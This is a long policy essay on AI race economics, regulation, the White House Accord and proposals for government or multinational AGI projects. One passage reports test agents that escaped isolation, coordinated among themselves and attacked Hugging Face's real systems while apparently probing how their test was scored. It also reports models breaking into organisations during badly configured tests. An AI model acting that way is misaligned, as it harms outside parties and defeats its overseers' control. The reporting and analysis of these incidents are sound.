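The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If Nvidia is right, the rule moves compute from Chinese companies to others, many of them American labs, so it partly acts as a subsidy for those labs. Whether the labs use the chips to improve safety or only to move faster again depends on θ.

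### What can go wrong with public money

The most common objection to industrial policy is that companies would have built the same things anyway. Suppose a government gives ten chip factories $1 billion each, but eight would have been built without the money. The government has spent $10 billion to get two extra factories, or $5 billion each. This objection is strong for American data centres, since their owners plan to invest over $700 billion this year without being paid to do so. It is weaker for advanced chip factories, which cost more to run in the United States than in Taiwan. Their owners also have little reason to consider how much everyone else would benefit from a chip supply that would survive a war.

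The government got less new manufacturing from the $8.9 billion Intel deal than one might expect, because Intel had already won those grants. Taxpayers gained shares, but the government gave up some of its power to make Intel build the factories when it removed terms that would have let it reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion.

Even a subsidy that brings more investment may mostly benefit the supplier. If Nvidia can't make more chips this year and a government pays 20% of the price, Nvidia can raise the price from $100 to $125, so buyers still pay $100 and Nvidia keeps the subsidy. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, find a similar danger in subsidies for companies that build products on AI models. A small subsidy can help everyone, but it can also lead the model's developer to share less technical information and raise its fee by more than the subsidy,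 leaving those companies paying more than before.

Another objection is that officials will help the companies they like, or make companies depend on their goodwill. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents about the Intel deal. A Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel in August 2025 against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He told the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The proposed terms weren't attractive, according to the minutes of a board meeting, but the directors approved the deal two days later. An Intel shareholder is suing and calls the deal extortion. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms. A hearing was due on 10 December 2026.

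Once the government owns part of a company, it has a financial interest in decisions that it is supposed to make impartially. The government owns part of Intel, but it also regulates Intel's exports, buys its chips and taxes its foreign rivals. The Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, holds seventeen of the government's stakes. No agency keeps a full list of these stakes, whereas the government's stakes in banks during the 2008 financial crisis had a dedicated inspector general. In March, accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares, Asianet Newsable reports, citing Fortune. No one has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage his assets in a trust.

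The government's Intel stake rose in value from $8.9 billion to about $43.9 billion by September 2026. The best argument for taking equity is that it lets the government share in a company's success in a way that ordinary grants don't. But the gain exists only on paper until the government sells, and it came during an AI boom. If demand for AI fell sharply, the shares would lose value just as the government collected less tax from the rest of the industry.

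European governments would share in the losses because they are promising to buy computing time from data centres that may not open until 2028, and will have to pay for it even if demand has fallen. If demand is high, they will have secured access that might otherwise have gone to richer customers. Belief in a race makes losses harder to limit, because a government that has called a chipmaker or a data centre essential to national security will find it difficult to let it fail.

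## How a race changes regulation

In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an order on government review of AI models before their release. He cancelled the ceremony because he thought the United States was leading China and everyone else and didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026).

The argument behind his decision is that a rule slows the country that adopts it and so helps its rival. This is a good reason to drop a rule only if the rule significantly delays labs, the rival's labs don't face a similar rule, and the delay affects who wins or how much they win.

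### How much time a rule costs

A rule requiring a safety plan costs a lab money but delays it little, because the lab can write the plan while its next model is training. A required wait before release delays the lab more, though the delays don't have to add up. Suppose a government reviews every model for 30 days. If the lab keeps training its next model during each review, its tenth model comes out 30 days later than it would have without reviews. If the lab has to stop training during each review, the tenth model comes out 300 days late.

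In the first case, the lab could also use the unreleased model in its own research. The review would delay income and feedback from customers, but it would hardly slow progress towards AGI. (For the same reason, it wouldn't prevent an accident inside the lab.)

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that gives the government up to 30 days with a new model before the company shows it to "trusted partners". The earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that public release usually comes after the partners get access, so customers may wait longer than 30 days.

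Accidents also slow labs down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). A rule that prevented such an accident could save a lab more time than compliance takes.

### Whether rivals face rules too

China regulates AI services while it competes. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep forbidden content out of its answers. Many must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026. That month, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some custom agents because of the rules.

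Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the American frontier despite these rules. They might have been closer without the rules, but a country can regulate AI products and still compete. The Chinese example is weaker evidence about limits on research, because the 2023 rules don't cover models that a company doesn't offer to the public. An American law that restricted the training of new models might have no Chinese equivalent, so the competitive argument against it would be stronger than the one against product rules.

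The European Union's changes to its AI Act seem to support the argument against rules only in part. The Act would have imposed duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, from August 2026. The EU's Omnibus law postponed these duties to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). It did so partly because of worry about competitiveness and partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

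The postponed duties mostly affect how companies use AI, so they could slow diffusion but would do little to slow a lab trying to build AGI. They also apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so an American developer can't gain an advantage over a French one in the European market by ignoring them, though it may gain one elsewhere.

### When the lost time matters

A 30-day delay can decide a race only if the lead is about that small. Trump says the United States is ahead of China "by a lot", and if he is right, the country would still be ahead after a month's review. The case against a review is stronger if the lead is a few weeks and coming first would bring a lasting advantage. If AI is an ordinary competitive market, a company delayed by a month would mostly lose that month's sales.

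Some rules could help the country that adopts them by speeding the diffusion of AI. A hospital may buy an AI system sooner if an independent auditor has checked it, just as people are more willing to fly because regulators inspect aircraft.

### A model of when regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers choose between safe and unsafe conduct. They share income from their products in each round, and the first to finish gets a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions, while unsafe ones save that money and work faster but may suffer a disaster and lose all their earnings. Over time, developers copy whichever conduct earns more.

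Suppose the prize is worth 10,000, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to reach it, and an unsafe one works 1.5 times as fast. With a prize this large and this near, income from products hardly matters. The table shows what a developer can expect from the prize, averaged over the rounds it takes, for three levels of risk:

| This developer and its rival | 20% risk of disaster | 60% risk | 90% risk |
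|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Safe, with an unsafe rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe, with a safe rival | 120 | 60 | 15 |
| Both unsafe | 60 | 30 | 7.5 |

When the risk is 60%, each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both were safe, so a rule that made them safe would raise their earnings from 30 to 50. When the risk is 20%, the same rule would lower their earnings from 60 to 50. When the risk is 90%, safe conduct spreads without a rule.

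If s is the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one, regulation helps when the risk of disaster is between these two values:

1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s)

When s is 1.5, this range runs from 33% to 78%. Adding developers widens the range and removes the region where safe conduct spreads by itself, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who takes the risk and wins.

Regulation also helps at lower levels of risk if precautions take little time. If skipping them makes a developer only 10% faster, regulation helps at any risk between 9% and 70%. Officials who believe that safety work barely slows a lab therefore have a reason to require it, even if they expect labs to do it anyway.

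The result is different when the prize is so far away that developers care mainly about income from their products. Suppose two developers share a market worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1 per round, and unsafe conduct carries a 20% risk of disaster. Inspectors have a 50% chance each round of catching an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing in that round. Each developer does better by being safe, whatever the other does, so both are safe and earn 1 each. Without inspectors, both would be unsafe and earn 1.6 each on average. Han and colleagues conclude that in a long race with little danger, governments may need to encourage risk-taking.

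These inspectors have almost no effect in the short race, because an unsafe developer that loses a round's income can still win the prize. A government that expects AGI soon would therefore need to control developers' speed or threaten much larger penalties.

The model includes only developers' earnings, so it leaves out harm to everyone else. It also gives more weight to a prize that takes fewer rounds to win. If we counted only the size of the prize and the chance of keeping it, safe conduct would be better for the two developers at almost any level of risk. The range in which rules do harm could therefore be much smaller than the formula gives, or might not exist for AGI.

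A later paper, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), places unequal developers in networks and also finds that the best conduct depends on how long the race will last. Officials don't know how long it will last or how great the risk is. Two officials could accept the model and still disagree about whether to regulate, because one expects a dangerous AGI in three years and the other expects better chatbots for decades.

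### State laws and the attempts to override them

American states have passed binding rules while Congress has debated them. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, release risk assessments with new models, and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the legal site Mondaq reported in April 2026. Illinois also requires safety audits, and California has created a process for approving AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

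Many technology companies want one national standard to replace these laws. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in May 2026 that a "patchwork" of state laws could disrupt innovation when it was critical to America's global competitiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). A company that meets the strictest law can often use the same plan and staff in every state, although different laws add paperwork. The objection is stronger where states' requirements conflict.

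The Senate rejected a broad override of state AI laws 99 to 1. Republicans tried again in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In March 2026 they considered adding an override to a package of children's online safety bills (PYMNTS, *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*).

Trump has also tried to act without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The department set up the task force in January, but several other steps had stalled by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws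 such as Colorado's.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state's law. But the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make a state change its law. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

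### A national law in exchange for fewer state rules

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and the most powerful models would have to publish safety plans and let independent auditors check them every six months. The auditors would have full access to company records and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

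A developer that didn't comply would face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Anthropic earns that much in under seven minutes at its latest reported rate, so the fine might deter a lab less than the bad publicity would. Inspectors would therefore struggle to enforce the rules in the short race, because a lab can pay the penalty and stay ahead.

The frontier part of the proposal became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It would bar new state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan published a different version, which would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

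Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, but Trump can veto any bill. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That figure includes voters worried about electricity bills as well as those worried about dangerous AI, so it doesn't show how many want safety audits.

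### What changed officials' minds

The White House became more interested in checking new models after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic first offered it only to selected partners, who could use it to repair their systems. Officials then considered requiring government clearance before models are released, and Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines.

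The order Trump signed in June was much weaker. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). Companies can then choose whether to share those models with the government before release. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* quotes the order as saying that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence. Officials who feared Mythos and those who feared China could both accept this compromise, because it offered the government information without letting it stop a release.

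The breach of Hugging Face followed on 11–13 July. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and had supposedly isolated about 1,200 of them from one another, but they found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's real systems. METR, which investigated the incident and reported in August 2026, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

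These incidents weaken the case for reviewing models only before release, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test. OpenAI also didn't know for a week that its agents had escaped. Rules on internal use and incident reporting would have been more relevant than a 30-day review.

The incidents probably strengthened support for regulation in the states, and Crowell & Moring says they helped prompt new state laws, although California passed the first of those laws, its frontier law, in 2025, before the incidents. The incidents had less effect on Trump, who has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. But the agreement he signed with AI companies in September commits the companies to keep their models from hacking.

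### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open turning these steps into law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

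Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Its tasks include preventing "overregulation" and reporting on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). When the White House launched the force, it gave it no role in enforcing the accord (El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*).

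On 3 December the companies met the task force and agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The dates make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, but a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

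The table compares what the main measures required in early December 2026:

| Measure | What a company must do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier law | Publish a safety plan and risk assessments, report serious incidents | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents | Binding from January 2027 |
| Illinois' law | Have safety audits | Binding |
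| June order on new models | Nothing, but it may give the government early access | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Not yet law |

None of these measures limits how fast a lab develops AI, so in Gan's model they would achieve much less than a common rule.

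### Calls to pace development

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked governments in an open letter to "pace" frontier AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar call on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies coordinate their speed, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported that month.

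The first step is the easiest for a lab to take alone, because having an evaluator inside needn't slow the lab down. Coordinating on speed is much harder, because a lab that slows down first may lose customers and an agreement between competitors to slow down may break competition law. The accord carries a similar legal risk, since its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination on the pace of development, according to Crowell & Moring. A law requiring every lab to slow down would remove both the legal risk and the risk of losing customers by slowing down first.

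The administration has refused to pass or support such a law. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and his vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Clayton sounds a little more open. He says his group will consider what Congress could do, and he has mentioned finance, where regulators worked with the industry to develop ways to measure risk.

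The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, takes a position between Amodei's and Trump's. In Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, its researchers say they aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, but want the government to be able to do it. Their main concern is AI that automates AI research. They suggest that the government decide at what point this would become severely dangerous, then give any lab that passes that point incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to helping people use existing AI.

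Unlike a general pause, this would let the lab keep selling its products and improving how customers use them. It would also affect the country's competitiveness less if Jeffrey Ding is right that diffusion matters more than invention. But a lab could describe risky research as safety work, because both can often use the same researchers and chips.

Fist and colleagues recommend policies meant to be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless. They want policies that don't put careful labs or countries at a disadvantage and don't create a regulator that a few companies could capture. Their recommendations cover transparency, the government's own expertise, risk management, ways to verify agreements, resilience, competition with China, and diplomacy. Fist and colleagues also want to extend the American lead over China to allow more time to manage the risks.

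Their first recommendation is that labs publish more about how AI is improving and how far they have automated their research. They don't want a law to require this, because publishing some breakthroughs could help foreign rivals. They also recommend that Congress require labs to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act already includes confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from a lab's internal use of its models.

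Most of these measures would take little time, although Trump might object that even they slow American labs. A public threshold could help labs, because they would know in advance what would trigger a limit. Without preparation, a government frightened by an accident might choose a blunter measure, such as a ban on new data centres. This possibility isn't remote, since in November American voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

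### Why a company may want rules for its rivals

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. As in Gan's model, a lab can have good reason to support a limit it wouldn't adopt alone, because it doesn't lose ground if its rivals have to slow down too.

The lab may also have a self-interested reason. A company that already employs auditors and lawyers loses little when a law requires its rivals to hire them. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is about 0.03% of OpenAI's revenue but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $100 million. The start-up may give up, which would let OpenAI charge more.

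A revenue threshold reduces this problem. The draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have exempted the start-up because its revenue is below $500 million, and only its larger competitors would have paid for audits. But a threshold doesn't help much if companies need a licence to train a powerful model. A newcomer could wait months for approval while the established labs kept selling, and officials might learn what a safe model looks like mainly from those labs. Standards that the accord's six signatories write among themselves could have a similar effect if Congress later turned them into law.

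In most of the models discussed earlier, fewer competitors make a race less dangerous, so a rule that protects incumbents could lower the risk even if the incumbents supported it for selfish reasons. But the public would face higher prices, and a few companies would hold more power. Duties that apply only to the largest labs, such as incident reports and outside audits, could avoid much of this harm.

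The details of a rule also give some evidence of why a company supports it. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models. These requirements would most burden the labs that have automated the most research, and Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of the company's research. Anthropic's support for these requirements would be better evidence of sincerity than its support for a licence that mainly kept newcomers out.

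## A state-run or multinational AGI project

Under American rules on AI, private companies still decide whether to build AGI. Some people want governments to take over that decision, and a few expect this to happen whether or not anyone wants it. Their plans range from government protection of the labs' secrets to government ownership of the labs.

### Degrees of state control

| Form | Who pays | Who decides | Who owns the result |
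|---|---|---|---|
| Security oversight of private labs | The labs, with some government help | The labs, within security rules | The labs |
| Partnership with government vetoes | Investors, plus government contracts | The labs, unless officials block a step | The labs |
| Merged national project | Government and the companies taking part | A director who answers to the government | Whoever the contracts name |
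| Full public ownership | Taxpayers | Officials | The state |
| Public model alongside private ones | Taxpayers | A public body | The public, often through free release |
| Multinational laboratory | Member states | A council of members | The members jointly, or everyone if it publishes |

The United States already has some security oversight of AI. In November 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to stop foreign states and criminals from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force has no authority over what the labs build. A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would require labs to get federal approval before deploying advanced AI, Cappelletti reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

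A merged project could take over only part of AI development. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, describes a central project limited to safety testing and pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The project would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The government would control the most dangerous step, and customers could still choose between suppliers.

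In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for full public ownership, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. Buying the companies would be extremely expensive. Before Anthropic's stock market listing, press reports valued it at nearly $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. The company had also committed to spend at least $518 billion on computing over the next decade, and reportedly couldn't cancel about 80% of that. A government that bought Anthropic would therefore also take on more than $400 billion in future bills.

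Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major communications technology has prompted calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of safety, security or jobs. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but the comparison is limited because AGI, unlike a telephone network, could design its own successor.

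The government could gain much of this control without buying anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains that the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence, and lets the president control how the supplies involved are distributed. If the government reserved most of the country's AI chips for its own project, other labs would still belong to their shareholders but couldn't train frontier models.

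### Aschenbrenner's forecast and the Commission's proposal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government AGI project in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the American government would be running one in some form by 2027 or 2028. He expected leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

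Aschenbrenner imagines a government AGI project as a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the government, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing. He doesn't think it would require literal nationalisation. Military uses would stay with the government, and companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed. He compares this to Boeing's use of technology from its bombers in the 707 airliner.

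He says his main claim is a prediction, but he also argues that a government project is the only sane option. He compares the coming shift to the start of the Covid pandemic, when officials dismissed the danger for weeks and then Congress spent more than a tenth of GDP.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that by 21 May 2026 there had been no merger, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coalition to build AGI. The government had also loosened its chip export controls. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines are still ahead, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong. But private investors are now supplying much of the money he expected from Congress, which removes one reason for the government to take over.

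The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations on 19 November 2024. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains (MeriTalk). *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024) describes contracts and funding for leading AI companies, and a "DX" rating, which makes suppliers fill an order before others. The companies would keep their staff, their models and presumably their profits, so the plan looks more like a large subsidy for the existing race than a replacement for it.

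Official plans since then, including the Genesis Mission and Trump's June 2026 order on new models, have also left the labs in private hands. Sanders and Casar instead want to stop the race with a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The House version covers AI trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and individuals who recklessly broke some of its rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard. Both versions went to committees in September 2026. Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

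### Keeping AGI from thieves without provoking an attack

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough to justify a government project, because a lead is worth little if spies can steal the model. He doubts that any private company could withstand a determined effort by a foreign intelligence service. Defending against one would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical protection of data centres, and only a government can provide some of these measures.

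Forethought agrees that one project would probably be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies would start earlier and try harder. The government could also protect several labs, or require them to protect themselves. Forethought concludes that merging the labs would do more to keep AGI from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

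*The Manhattan Trap* argues that China will keep up if it can steal from the project, but may attack if very good security prevents theft. If the first superintelligence could overcome a nuclear power, as advocates of racing assume, China might risk a limited strike on data centres or chip factories rather than wait. Concentrating the work at one site would make such a strike easier.

In one war game about a race to advanced AI, players who were falling behind regularly resorted to military conflict. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. China could slow an American project by blockading the island.

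Katzke and Futerman, who wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, see three ways a state could build superintelligence without much risk of war:

- Its rival doesn't realise what superintelligence could do. But then the rival isn't racing, and the state has no need to race either.
- The state hides its progress, which would be very hard for such a large project.
- The rival thinks it may win. This requires a close race, in which neither side has time to spare for safety.

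The argument is strong against anyone who assumes that AGI would bring military dominance. It matters less if AGI spreads gradually, because China would then have little reason to attack and the United States little reason to start an emergency project.

Distrust could still start a race that neither country wants, as in a stag hunt. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. An inspection agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5% would reverse the decision.

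### Whether one project would leave more time for safety

Aschenbrenner argues that the leader in the race may need to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems before it builds a more powerful AI. Competing labs would have to agree to slow down together, whereas a single director could order a delay. He isn't sure that a government would handle this well, but he is sure that start-ups would handle it worse.

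The size of the American lead would depend on how China responded. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that putting American AI chips under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which would bring larger models forward by about a year. Suppose that American labs would otherwise reach AGI in month 36 and Chinese labs in month 42, and that the merger moves the American date to month 24. If China pools its own chips and gains nine months, it reaches AGI in month 33, and the American lead grows from six months to nine. If China gains 15 months, the lead shrinks to three.

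Even in the better case, a project that spent its whole lead on safety would finish in month 33, three months sooner than if the labs had never merged. It would have nine months to study an almost finished AGI, which may be more useful than studying weaker models for the same time. But it would have to use those months for safety, which Forethought thinks might be politically harder for a project the government had set up to beat China.

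The merger might not speed up the work. A large government project could be slow and bureaucratic, and fewer teams would try different ideas. Some researchers would leave rather than accept constant surveillance. Others were born abroad, including in China, and might not pass the vetting.

A merger would end the race between American companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. It would also remove useful incentives for labs to look for faults in one another's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. China would still be a rival, and two competitors are enough for a damaging race. Regulation could instead slow several labs without merging them, but Aschenbrenner thinks it would move too slowly in a year when AI changed every week.

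### Who would control the people in charge

Supporters of a public project object to the power that AGI would give company heads. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear comparison is useful here because it shows the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals.

But Gibbons points out that an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and some members of Congress want to limit that power. A government that treated AGI like a nuclear weapon could transfer sole control of it from a chief executive to a president.

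Aschenbrenner replies that the armed forces could already seize power but don't, because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders hold them back. He would also have the Senate confirm the project's leading officials. But a military coup needs thousands of people to obey. Aschenbrenner himself notes that a company head with superintelligence might not need employees' help, since AI would have replaced most of them. By the same reasoning, a president with superintelligence might not need the help of soldiers or officials.

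*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence would have to obey constitutional principles even when its operators told it not to. Nobody has worked out how to write these principles or who could change them, and officials in a secret race would have little time to debate these questions publicly.

Private labs can slightly limit the government's power by refusing some work, as Anthropic did over mass surveillance. If the labs were merged into one project, there would be no outside lab left to refuse. There would also be fewer independent experts who could discover that someone had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to one person.

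A government could require checks and balances in a single project and let private companies sell its models. Forethought doubts these measures would last, because they would depend on policy, and a project with enormous power could ignore them. Competing companies, by contrast, share their best products because they would otherwise lose customers.

Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the labs would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Its researchers stress that they could easily be wrong. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, but say many people put it higher. Someone who thought the chance was 50%, and that one careful project could halve it, might reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship.

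### Where the Manhattan Project comparison fails

The government was the only possible buyer of an atomic bomb, so it could decide what to build and when to stop. AI companies have millions of customers besides the government. If the government took over Anthropic, it would have to decide whether hospitals and software companies could keep using Claude. If it cut them off, a rival country might supply them instead.

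The bomb project was also secret. The Army built and guarded whole towns for it, as CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes. Even Vice President Truman didn't know about the project until he became president. Soviet spies still stole important information, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. An AGI project would start with less secrecy, because the labs' researchers already know each other's methods and the data centres are easy to see.

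Secrecy also kept some scientists from voicing their doubts about the bomb, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. They had joined the project because they feared Nazi Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work continued, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan that August. A government that starts an emergency project because of a rival may therefore find it hard to stop when the rival drops out.

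AGI has no test that would clearly show a project had succeeded, as the July 1945 explosion in New Mexico did for the Manhattan Project. OpenAI and Microsoft couldn't settle on a lasting test even when billions of dollars depended on it. Without a clear finish, a project could keep its emergency powers for years, because its leaders could always say that the next model would achieve AGI.

No private industry was building atomic bombs in 1942. DuPont and Chrysler worked as contractors on a state-controlled project. A commentary in the South China Morning Post contrasts this with the Genesis Mission, where it describes the American government as a tenant of technology companies. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP, which Berg and Ho put at about $122 billion in today's economy. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest about six times that much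 in 2026. Even if only half of that pays for AI in the United States, private spending would be about three times the wartime peak.

A new Manhattan Project would therefore add less money than the name suggests. It could still pool the labs' chips and speed up power plant construction. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a project with Apollo-sized funding could, by the end of 2027, train a model using about 10,000 times as many computing operations as were used to train GPT-4. They caution that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, and that such a large increase requires smaller experiments first, which take time regardless of funding.

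A more basic difference, according to Gibbons, is that a nuclear weapon kills people after one person decides to launch it, whereas a released AI model could cause harm later, when many people misuse it. Controlling the person at the top is therefore not enough. A public project that sold access to its AI would need the same defences against hackers and terrorists as a private lab.

### What a "CERN for AI" could be

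CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is a popular model for a multinational AGI project. European governments founded it in 1954 to share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. Richer members pay more, but every member has one vote. Its founding treaty excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

People use "CERN for AI" to describe very different plans. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has compared the EU's planned AI gigafactories to a CERN for AI. But the gigafactories' users will decide what to build there and will own what they build.

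The Multinational AGI Consortium, a 2023 proposal that *The Manhattan Trap* cites, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. The plan would end the race if every capable country joined and obeyed the ban. But the consortium couldn't publish its models as CERN publishes its results, because anyone could use them to continue the work elsewhere.

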